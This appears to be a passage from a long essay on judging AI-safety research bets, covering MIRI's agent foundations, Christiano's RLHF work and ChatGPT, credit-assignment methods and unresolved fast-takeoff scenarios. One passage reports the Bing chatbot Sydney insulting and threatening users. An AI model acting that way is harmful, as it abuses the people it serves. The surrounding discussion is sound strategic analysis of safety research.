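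Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he took the other work into account. Both figures assume that the research first reaches a high level of maturity. If the chance of that were one in five, for example, the 10% figure would fall to 2%.

Even so, he wanted some of this research to continue. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if the work turned out to matter. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the work mattered, and was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

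### Did MIRI bet against deep learning?

Critics often say that MIRI bet heavily against deep learning and lost. A MIRI staff member replied to one of them, agreeing that this was true in two ways. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had expected some other approach, neither neural networks nor traditional symbolic AI, to reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. MIRI also believed that deep learning systems could not be aligned in practice, so it tried to find approaches to AI that would be easier to align. According to the staff member, MIRI thought this effort would probably fail but was worth trying because its expected value was high enough.

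Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, but the decision to search for other approaches needs a separate test. The staff member argued that MIRI would have lost the more important bet only if deep learning had turned out to be easy to align, and said that MIRI was as pessimistic as ever about aligning it. But finding an approach that is easier to align helps only if AI developers have time to adopt it. The success of deep learning left them less time and less reason to switch, even if aligning it is as hard as MIRI feared.

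Some defenders reply that agent foundations never depended on how people would build AI. Yudkowsky has said that MIRI worked on problems in formal logic knowing that logic describes the real world badly. MIRI wanted to assume away all but one of the big obstacles so that several people could work on the one that remained. Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee cited earlier, says that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never crucial to MIRI's view, because any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe.

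This is a better defence of MIRI's warnings than of its research. A general warning can hold for many kinds of AI, but a theory is useful only if engineers can connect it to the systems they build. Dewey pointed out in 2017 that agent foundations was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. So the research involved a bet on the form AI would take, even if MIRI did not intend one.

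It is harder than either side suggests to establish what Yudkowsky believed and when. One critic claimed that as late as 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI was the more likely route to general AI. In January 2026 the same critic looked up the old online exchanges, found that they had misremembered important details, and said that readers should treat the critic's recollections as unreliable.

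The most common defence is that MIRI knew its bet was a long shot. Some critics accept this as a reason to have made it. One accused Yudkowsky of betting against neural networks by hiring mathematicians and philosophers, but still thought it reasonable for at least one team to make that bet in case deep learning enthusiasts were wrong.

It is less clear whether MIRI saw it as a long shot at the time. In 2018 someone at MIRI wrote a few friends a list of reasons for hope, and published it in 2021. According to the list, MIRI's leading researchers thought alignment was doable and felt pretty good about their current research. This doesn't contradict the later account, since people can believe a problem is solvable and still expect to fail at it, but the list is more hopeful and was written before the failure.

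### Bets that fail gracefully

The probability of success is only part of a bet's value, because some bets do much more damage than others when they fail. Two projects might each have a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 units. If the first fails, it loses 2 units of money and time. If the second fails, it also speeds up a dangerous technology, for a total loss of 15 units. The expected value is 8.2 for the first project (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 2) and −3.5 for the second (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 15). A bet fails gracefully if the loss is little more than the original stake and people are still free to try something else.

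Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, used this idea to defend MIRI in 2026. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises his earlier retrospective on the field as accusing a significant part of the alignment community of potentially fatal strategic errors that it could still fix. Ngo thought much of the field had given up on scientific understanding in favour of improving existing systems and gaining power. He considered agent foundations the only area that consistently aimed at deep understanding.

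Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who also works on decision theory, objected that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai said that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated its plans around 2013 and didn't clearly retract them until much later. He also said that a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had told him some time after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Dai noted that by 2016 MIRI was moving, or had moved, towards a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task.

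This is decent evidence that MIRI wanted to build something eventually, but weak evidence about what an extra grant in 2016 would have paid for. The most specific part of it is second-hand. Another researcher, who helped with a paper on how agent foundations might be useful, says that building a reliable agent was only a distant goal, as building rockets might be for a high-school physics student. Only two of the routes in that paper involved building agents.

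Ngo's main defence, which did not depend on the date, was that even if MIRI planned to build an AI, it would start by trying to solve agent foundations and would not have put much money or computing power into systems it didn't understand. If that first step failed, the plan would stop there without doing much harm. If it succeeded, MIRI would understand agency far better and could revise the rest of the plan.

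The first half of this defence is persuasive, since MIRI neither solved agent foundations nor built a dangerous AI. The second half is more doubtful, and Dai's reply addressed it by supposing that MIRI had succeeded. A small team that had solved the theory might have become confident enough to build a powerful system while still being wrong about what people should want from it. A plan can therefore fail harmlessly at its first step but do serious harm if it fails at the second. MIRI never reached the second step, so the harmless result doesn't show that the whole plan was safe.

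The theory might also have done harm. In the same discussion, one commenter asked what insight from agent foundations could help alignment without also helping people build more powerful AI. Another suggested that the mathematics of expected utility had plausibly sped up reinforcement learning by making "reward" a meaningful idea. Ngo's intuition is that theory helps alignment more than capabilities, but he acknowledged that he had yet to make the case. Even research that fails without doing harm uses up years that talented people could have spent on something else.

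### Scoring MIRI's bet

MIRI's 2013 decision looks reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Deep learning was still one promising method among several, and a theory meant to cover any kind of AI was a sensible response to not knowing which kind would come. MIRI still deserves some blame for not studying neural networks closely, since it could have assigned one or two people to them without giving up the theory. By 2017 the evidence was much less favourable to MIRI's approach. Deep learning had mastered Go, and outside reviewers had been unimpressed with MIRI's papers. Soares answered Dewey's criticisms publicly and in detail, but Open Philanthropy staff had spent more than 100 hours, with MIRI's help, trying to write a more detailed case for the research and had not found one that persuaded them. The arguments MIRI could offer others did not fully support its belief that a catastrophe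 was very likely without this research.

MIRI does worse on stating probabilities. Soares told Open Philanthropy in advance that he gave only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think one of the papers good on its own, and 20% for another. But the public exchanges about the programme contain no comparable figure, written at the start, for the chance that agent foundations would succeed. The clearest number is 10%, from Dewey, a sceptic.

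Those exchanges don't contain a public stopping condition either. MIRI did eventually stop, and a staff member later reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. They deserve credit for saying so, since many organisations never do. But without a condition stated before the failure, an outsider can't tell whether they stopped at a sensible time or several years late.

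The charge that MIRI overlooked alternatives is the weakest. MIRI knew about the approach Dewey preferred, and Yudkowsky had written a critique of Christiano's version of it, arguing that it could not produce an aligned and powerful AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He may have been wrong, but he had considered the alternative.

Dewey's assessment is the best evidence in MIRI's favour, because he was an informed sceptic who did not know how things would turn out. He thought the research would probably not help, but still wanted a group of about MIRI's size to continue it. His assessment supports the view that agent foundations was a good bet at the time as a small part of the field's work, but not the stronger view that most of the field should have joined in or that nothing else was likely to work.

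MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 was a separate bet, and outsiders can say much less about it. Sabien describes it as an ambitious project involving many people, built on a speculative idea that "had a shot at being amazing". He also thinks MIRI is fairly well calibrated when it estimates the chance that something will work. But he didn't give a probability for this project or list the options it displaced, and MIRI had by then adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default. If MIRI seeks money for a similar project, a donor should first ask for its estimate of the chance of success.

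## Working out what a research bet changed

To score a bet ex post, a judge compares what happened with what would have happened without the bet, which nobody observed. The difference is the bet's counterfactual impact. If a team publishes a technique in 2017 that someone else would have found in 2020, the counterfactual impact is the effect of having the technique three years earlier. The team gets credit for the technique's effects after 2020 only if the head start changed them.

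### Two groups and one result

Suppose two groups work on a problem whose solution is worth 100. In the first case, either group could have solved it alone, while in the second, solving it required both.

| | A works alone | B works alone | Both work | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

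Each figure correctly measures what would have changed if that group alone had not taken part. But the figures are not shares of the credit, because they add up to zero in the first case and to twice the benefit in the second.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always add up to the total. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when that contributor joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If either group is enough, the first to join adds all 100, and if both are needed, the second does. Each group joins first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets 50 in both cases.

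In 2019 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Shapley values are better than counterfactual impact for dividing credit among charities and donors. The usual objection is that Shapley values give bad advice to someone making a single decision. Suppose group A or group B could produce a result worth 100 alone, B is certain to do the work, and joining would cost A 30. A's Shapley value of 50 makes joining look worthwhile, but A would spend 30 without changing the result.

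Relying on counterfactual impact can also lead to bad decisions when several groups do it. Suppose a project worth 100 needs two groups, and each would have to spend 60. Each group's counterfactual impact is 100, so both go ahead, and together they spend 120 to get 100. Each group's Shapley value is only 50, less than the 60 it would spend, so both would have declined if they had used that measure. Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide when the other groups' choices are already settled, and the Shapley value is more useful when the groups are choosing together.

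The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. If both groups are needed, counting B as two indispensable people reduces A's share from 50 to 33, although the work hasn't changed. The calculation also needs a value for every combination of contributors. Ten contributors have 1,024 combinations, most of which never existed. A judge who doesn't know what would have happened without one research team can't find out by averaging over more hypothetical cases.

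The same arithmetic applies to harm. If three companies are each about to release a risky product, each can truthfully say that its release makes little difference. A Shapley calculation would give each company a third of the blame, while counterfactual impact would assign them none. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes the launch of ChatGPT as a roughly similar situation. Ngo expects the team behind it reasoned that someone else would release a chatbot if they did not. But the most likely competitors were also researchers who cared about alignment, and they were telling themselves the same thing.

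### Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to act in ways people approved of, and RLHF is the most basic version of this. He expected it to run into trouble once AI systems did things people could not evaluate, so he saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. One proposal for scalable oversight was debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Another was Christiano's iterated amplification, which combines many copies of a model that imitates people.

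The scenario that mattered most for this bet was that powerful AI would come from scaling up familiar methods such as deep learning, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo criticizes what Christiano did with this forecast but thinks it has proved correct.

Someone who mainly wanted debate to work might have skipped RLHF. Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at the AI company Anthropic, argued in reply to Ngo that this would have been bad science, because debate also uses human judgments. If researchers had not already tried the simpler method and debate seemed to work, they could not tell whether human judgments alone would have done as well.

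In 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work from 2017 to 2020. He said RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that doing it earlier let safety researchers start on the next step and steered the field towards a method with an explicit, adjustable target instead of a collection of hacks.

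He also conceded that most of the follow-up work did not succeed on models the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He accepted that safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He thought the more serious charge against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

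### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022. He guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more powerful, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

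When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka gave a calculation to support it. He estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT had to account for only 8% to 20% of that for the figure to hold.

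Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the credits would add up to far more than the whole. This is the same problem as the two groups with 100 each. He later softened the objection because independent effects partly cancel out. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each push it up or down by $10 billion.

Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion, which came to 2–5% of the total, once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than one week. Including other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as likely as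 other AI spending to speed up general AI, and he worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differed by a few months at most. Even if RLHF gets half the credit for ChatGPT, it brought general AI forward by no more than two weeks on Christiano's figures and by four to eight weeks on Habryka's. Both estimates come from multiplying guesses together, and both were made in early 2023, before most of the investment boom. *What just happened?* cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Someone who thinks ChatGPT set off that boom will find $10 billion far too low. Christiano thought people had not noticed how good language models had become before ChatGPT, and that without it they would have noticed when GPT-4 came out, which was less than four months after ChatGPT's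 release.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Christiano had claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. This is the most nearly testable part of his defence, and Ngo challenged it with a result from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. According to OpenAI's announcement, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

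The sentence Ngo quotes calls the larger model only "GPT-3". He adds, citing a figure in the paper, that OpenAI had given it supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers). His argument depends on this detail because, if the larger model had received no such training, the result would show only that some kind of fine-tuning helps a great deal, which Christiano accepted.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the result probably exaggerates the benefit, because InstructGPT had learned to please the raters who were judging it. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that it could plausibly greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage. He then said he was not confident about what would have happened without RLHF. He mainly objected that Christiano had helped publish a striking result about RLHF and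 then left it out of his analysis of RLHF's effects.

Two other comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF any better. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating answers that human reviewers rated highly. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, although one user who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT much better. OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions. The older method also used human ratings, so this was a comparison of two ways to use feedback.

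The other case is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It insulted and threatened users, and Habryka and Ngo both treat it as an example of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft did not use RLHF began as an outsider's guess, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. They noted that Sydney repeated itself more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF.

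This evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better and was especially good at preventing embarrassing answers, which matters a lot to a company protecting its reputation. Christiano probably underrated it. However, we can't infer from raters' preferences how many users or investors a slightly worse chatbot would have attracted. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built for conversation, none of which required RLHF.

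### Would others have done it soon?

Christiano's best example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell language models. Habryka wanted to see examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano or OpenAI.

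Such teams are hard to find among the leading companies. Anthropic's early staff came largely from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on an RLHF-trained chatbot called Sparrow at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had previously worked on the same methods at OpenAI. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that he had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but that it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot. If Hassabis needed persuading, other people might have been slow to try it.

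But the lack of independent teams is weaker evidence than Habryka suggests. Once a group publishes a method that works, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so independent inventions would be rare even if many people were capable of them. The incentive to develop such a method also grew quickly as language models improved. Someone else would probably have trained a language model with RLHF, or with a cruder substitute, within a few years of OpenAI. The harm depends on how long the delay would have been, and it is much harder to say whether that is six months or three years.

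### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reply, which would apply even if RLHF did speed up AI progress. It concerned overhangs, which are unused stocks of something that AI progress needs, such as computer chips, money or easy ideas. If researchers hold back while the stock grows, someone may later use it all at once and cause an abrupt jump. On this view, progress now uses up the stock and slows progress later, when AI is more dangerous and people most need time. Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more suddenly. He also thought it would be significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because $1 billion runs would leave more room for a sudden increase.

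Suppose that without early work, AI reaches a dangerous range of ability in 2032 and passes through it in 6 months. With early work, it gets there in 2029 but takes 18 months to pass through, because fewer chips exist by then. The early work removes 36 months of preparation before the dangerous range and adds 12 months within it. This is a net benefit if a month of research on nearly dangerous AI is worth more than three months of earlier research. It might be, since researchers could study the real systems and governments would have something concrete to react to.

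A commenter replied to Ngo that the argument had always been about the speed of progress at a given level of ability, whatever the date. The usual criticism, which Ngo makes, is that doing things earlier just makes everything happen earlier, and it therefore misses the point.

Ngo's better objection is that the argument works only if something nobody is speeding up, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. In practice, one group used the argument to justify faster algorithms and another used it to justify more investment, each assuming that some other limit would hold. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. He later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have increased the stock of computing power.

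ChatGPT, for example, showed people what language models could already do, as Christiano wanted, and so used up one overhang. But it also attracted money that companies spent on chips. If that spending shortens the passage through the dangerous range to 6 months in the 18-month example above, the early work has lost three years without any gain.

Some researchers now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without more hardware. Ngo thinks this possibility defeats the overhang argument. A commenter disagreed, because even that process would run more slowly with fewer chips. Another replied that the rapid improvement now looks likely to come when chip spending is growing fastest, which would mean that the attempt to use up the overhang came at about the worst possible time. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's record, agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked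 in retrospect.

The argument is coherent, but it is a weak defence of RLHF in particular. It requires an estimate of how much chip spending ChatGPT caused, and it becomes weaker the more important RLHF was to ChatGPT.

### Did the safety benefit need this work?

If others would soon have developed RLHF, they would also soon have produced whatever safety benefits it brought. One critic made this argument to Christiano, saying that if RLHF was inevitable, his work on it had been neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. So the benefit depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

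Ngo answers that they did very little. He says the next step in scalable oversight has essentially never arrived. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on it at OpenAI, and neither got far. Instead, Anthropic handed more and more of the human's role to AI models. Christiano's concession about the size of models also suggests this, since researchers who start early gain little if the follow-up methods don't work yet.

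Marks thinks Ngo dismisses the benefits too quickly. Today's AI systems could do much more damage than they do, and he thinks the main reason they don't is how companies have trained them. They also reason in text that people can read, and they are fairly useful for tasks whose results are hard to check. He credits much of this to the choice to build AI from language models, which some alignment researchers promoted as a safer route. Ngo replied that most of this was luck.

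Commenters on *What just happened?* also debated whether companies would have solved these problems anyway. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that abuses its customers, so it has a strong motive to fix the problem. If that motive is enough, safety researchers add more by working on dangers that don't yet hurt sales. One commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to wait until it is solved. The objection is sound, but safety research that also improves a product is still easier to replace than other safety research, and RLHF improved the product more than almost anything else.

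### Can a convenient counterfactual justify anything?

Ngo draws on this dispute to argue more broadly that the past could have gone differently in so many ways that people can nearly always find a scenario in which their work did good. A researcher who wants to join a prestigious company will tend to find such a scenario.

The estimated effect of a research bet depends on when others would have done the same work. Suppose each month by which RLHF arrived early did 3 units of good and 2 units of harm, and nobody knows whether others would have developed it at once or 12 months later. The net benefit of its early arrival could then be either 0 or 12 units.

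| Head start assumed for the good | Head start assumed for the harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | +12 |
| None | None | 0 |
| 12 months | None | +36 |
| None | 12 months | −24 |

In the first two rows, the judge uses the same imagined world for both columns, so changing the head start changes the size of the answer but not whether the bet did good or harm. The large numbers come from using one world for the good and another for the harm. A defender can say that nobody else would have made the AI safe but that others would have made it powerful anyway, and a critic can say the reverse. One commenter called the defender's version a kind of accounting fraud.

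Habryka suspected something like this. He recalled people who worked on RLHF before ChatGPT telling him that it would not matter commercially, and also that it probably wouldn't happen without them. He said he might be misremembering what Christiano in particular had said, and Christiano denied ever thinking that nobody else would do it.

Christiano's position can pass the test. He said his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and that others would have done it once it did. If so, the head start could have helped research for several years while bringing chatbots forward by only a few months, and he can legitimately count the good over a longer period than the harm. But he has to show that companies would have caught up quickly once they had a reason to, which is the disputed point about Schulman and DeepMind.

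Ngo's claim is therefore too strong as a claim about logic, because requiring one consistent story rules out many excuses. It is more convincing as a claim about evidence, because the 3 and the 2 in the table stand for quantities nobody has measured, and a small change in either could reverse the sign of the result. Someone who wants a particular answer could easily use the overhang argument to shrink the 2 or even turn it into a benefit.

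Ngo would like people to treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. A commenter he calls Lukas replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard but that he saw no good alternative, and that strict rules against it would exclude many good projects. Ngo can't avoid counterfactuals either, since "RLHF was important for ChatGPT" is a claim about a world without RLHF. His criticism is stronger where readers can check it, as with his claim that the original version of Christiano's defence didn't mention ChatGPT, which had come out shortly before.

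### Credit for work left undone

A research group that would be blamed for speeding up dangerous technology should get credit for declining to do so, but it rarely does. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, gave an example in the comments on *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and continued its theoretical work. Kulveit says a group gets roughly zero credit for steps it doesn't take. He thinks ACS might have grown and made its members richer and more famous if it had pursued these ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, at least until 2026.

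It is unclear how much harm this prevented. ACS may have shown good character but delayed almost nothing, since Kulveit himself calls the ideas clear and low-hanging, and other researchers published work in 2022 on getting models to reason step by step.

Restraint resembles the case in which both groups are needed, because if either of two companies could start a race by releasing a chatbot, both must hold back to prevent it. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and kept it private to avoid accelerating competition, although the main public source for this is its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint gained at most a short delay. The ex ante score could still be good. If there was a 20% chance that everyone else would also wait, and a race would do 100 units of harm, holding back had an expected value of 20 units before counting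 any delay. But Anthropic also gave up the public influence that went to OpenAI.

Outsiders also find it hard to see when a lab has held back research. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew the criticism after readers produced evidence, including a report that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

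The opposite mistake is to believe everyone who claims to have kept a dangerous idea secret. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of the idea, a short code that doesn't reveal the idea but lets people check later that a document existed on a certain date. Others pointed out that this proves only that someone had the idea. Showing that it would have worked might take experiments that a cautious group has decided not to run, and most of the difficulty in advancing AI may lie in the work that follows an idea. Reducing the credit of groups that did harm is probably easier than rewarding groups that say they avoided it, and would at least stop a funder from ranking a group like ACS below one that became famous by doing what ACS declined to do.

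### When there was no better route

If RLHF did more to advance capabilities than alignment, that would be a bad result, but it would show a mistake only if a better option had been available. In a discussion of an earlier post by Ngo, one commenter suggested that making AI more powerful was much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to the importance of general AI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If every realistic plan would have led to a similar balance between capabilities and alignment progress, it isn't clear that choosing RLHF was a mistake.

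This defence depends on which alternatives people could see at the time. In the comments on *What just happened?*, one participant argued that the alignment community had nearby alternatives, such as refusing to work on capabilities or staying out of the leading companies. He expected that alignment would be further along at today's level of AI ability if the community had chosen them, even if what it actually did was still better than if it had never existed.

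The answer for RLHF depends on the date. In 2017 Christiano and his colleagues were training simulated robots and game players. The work was cheap and far from any product, and it tested an assumption that several alignment proposals relied on. It is hard to name a clearly better option at the time. By 2020 they were applying the method to language models at a company racing to make those models larger. It was easier by then to foresee that getting models to do what people ask would help sell them. They could have kept more of the research private or worked on oversight methods with less commercial use. They could also have decided in advance to stop if debate and similar methods failed on the models they had.

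A commenter reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, who has been scathing about most alignment research, had praised one of the RLHF papers at the time. Another commenter identified it as a follow-up on summarising text, and said Yudkowsky particularly liked that the researchers predicted the method would break down if pushed too hard and then measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

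## Scoring a bet before its scenario has arrived

Companies have used RLHF for years, so people can argue about what it changed. Other research bets have no comparable record. If a team designs a method for controlling an AI system that improves abruptly, nobody can observe whether the method works until a system improves that way.

### Four states of a bet

At any given date, a research bet is in one of four states. The table describes them for that control method.

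| State | What has happened | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario pending | No AI system has improved that abruptly, but one still might | Incomplete |
| Scenario arrived, work helped | A system improved abruptly, and the method prevented a disaster | Good |
| Scenario arrived, work did not help | A system improved abruptly, and the method failed or made no difference | Bad, by at least the cost of the work |
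| Scenario ruled out | AI passed through the dangerous range gradually, so the jump can no longer happen | The work's side benefits minus its cost |

A bet is unresolved while its scenario is pending. Fast takeoff is still pending, although people disagree about how strongly the record so far counts against it.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They may know, for example, that a patient has survived for at least five years, but not how long the patient will live. Recording a death on the last day of the trial would make the treatment look worse than it is, and recording a cure would make it look better. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and they use only the fact that the patient survived at least that long.

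Suppose a funder has made 20 bets. The scenario arrived for three of them, and the work helped in one of those three. Five scenarios have been ruled out and 12 are pending. The success rate among the tested bets is one in three. Counting the ruled-out and pending bets as failures would lower it to 5%, even though none of them has been tested. One in three isn't a reliable estimate for the 12 pending bets, because scenarios that arrive early may be easier or harder to prepare for than those that arrive late.

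Years that pass without a scenario arriving can be evidence against it. If a scenario has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, spread evenly over the period, then after ten years without it the chance that it arrives in the remaining ten is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The funder who started with 10% may have judged correctly, but should use 5.3% when deciding whether to renew the grant. In the running example, work on fast takeoff stops being the better choice at about 5%, so ten years without the scenario would bring the funder close to switching. If the funder had always expected the scenario to come in the second decade or not at all, the chance would still be 10%. Anyone making such a bet therefore needs to write down how likely the scenario is, when it should arrive and what would rule it out, because a bet without a date can stay pending forever.

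### The argument for unlikely scenarios

Leverage weighting means choosing work by the probability of each scenario times the difference one's effort would make in it. As an argument for funding the fast-takeoff project in the running example, it has four premises:

1. Fast takeoff has a small but real probability (10%).
2. If it happens, the work would raise the chance of a good outcome noticeably (by 2 percentage points).
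3. No other use of the same money has a higher product of probability and effect (the slow-takeoff project has 0.0009, against 0.002).
4. A good outcome is worth about the same in either scenario, and the funder should choose the highest expected value.

If all four premises are true, the funder should fund the fast-takeoff project even though it expects a fast takeoff not to happen. Each premise can fail separately. If a good outcome after a fast takeoff were worth less than 45% as much as one after a slow takeoff, premise 4 would fail and the slow-takeoff project would be the better bet. Premise 3 depends on what other people are funding, since a tenth team working on fast takeoff will probably add less than the first.

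In 2022 Yudkowsky criticised a kind of reasoning that can look like leverage weighting. Someone has a scheme that works only if an unlikely assumption is true, and reasons that everyone will die if it is false, so they may as well act as if it were true. He observed that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and lose count of the assumptions they have made. Three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each have a one in a thousand chance of all being true. Leverage weighting keeps that 0.001 in the calculation, while the people he criticised replace it with 1.

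He also doubted that such schemes would work even if their assumptions held. He expects alignment to be an unforgiving field, and he thought that in such a field a plan that seems on paper to have a 40% chance of working has practically none. This objection challenges premise 2, and it could change a funder's choice even if it is only partly right. In the running example, the fast-takeoff project falls behind once its effect drops below 0.9 percentage points, so a funder who suspects the estimate is more than double the true effect should choose the other project.

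A reply to Yudkowsky, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, uses an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering to defend planning for unlikely victories. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come, while knowing that it probably won't. The essay also warns against assuming that a particular clever scheme will work, and suggests that people who can't see any outs should spend their time looking for them.

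Several commenters objected that a researcher, unlike a Magic player, doesn't know what is in the deck, and may ruin outs they haven't noticed by playing to the ones they can think of. One added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawn to desperate plans could outweigh many drawn to sensible ones. These objections are strongest against drastic, irreversible actions. They are weaker against small research projects that leave everyone else free to try something different, and those projects are usually what leverage weighting is needed to justify.

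### When "I only gave it 10%" is an excuse

When a bet disappoints, a defender of leverage weighting can always say that its scenario was unlikely from the start. This may be true and is hard to refute for a single bet, but it can be tested across many bets, because about one in ten of the scenarios should arrive.

Suppose a funder has bet on 30 unrelated scenarios, giving each a 10% chance of arriving by its deadline, and all 30 deadlines have passed without any of them arriving. If the estimates were right, about three scenarios should have arrived, and the chance that none would was 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. If each scenario really had a 1% chance, the chance that none would arrive was about 74%. This result is about 17 times as probable under 1% as under 10%, so the funder's estimates were probably too high.

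This test checks only the scenario probabilities, not whether the work would have helped. It works only if the funder recorded each probability in advance, because people misremember their own forecasts. Each forecast also needs a deadline, because without one the funder can count every apparent failure as still pending.

The scenarios also have to be unrelated, because thirty projects that all assume fast takeoff amount to a single bet. More often, the assumptions are different but partly related. One project may assume fast takeoff, another that a single company will lead the field, and a third that governments will react too late. A person with one picture of how AI will develop may believe all of these, and if that picture is wrong, many of the bets will fail together.

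Statisticians estimate how much independent information such a set contains with the formula

effective number of bets = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of bets and ρ is the average correlation between them. With 30 bets and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 30 ÷ 6.8, or about 4.4. A funder with a long list of grants may thus have made only four or five real tests of its judgment.

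*Playing in the dark*, the 2026 essay that compared AI safety with poker, bases its advice to fund varied projects partly on this problem. It argues that too many people follow the same model of the risk, which would be fine if anyone could check the model. Variety protects against a mistaken worldview. But the essay also claims that ideas most people find unpromising are systematically undervalued, and its only evidence is a comparison with venture capital. Most unpromising ideas probably deserve their reputation. A venture fund also learns within a decade which companies made money and can correct its taste for strange ideas, whereas a funder of work on fast takeoff may never get that feedback.

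### What a judge can check in the meantime

A judge doesn't have to wait for the scenario before scoring any of the bet. Four parts are at least partly open to inspection.

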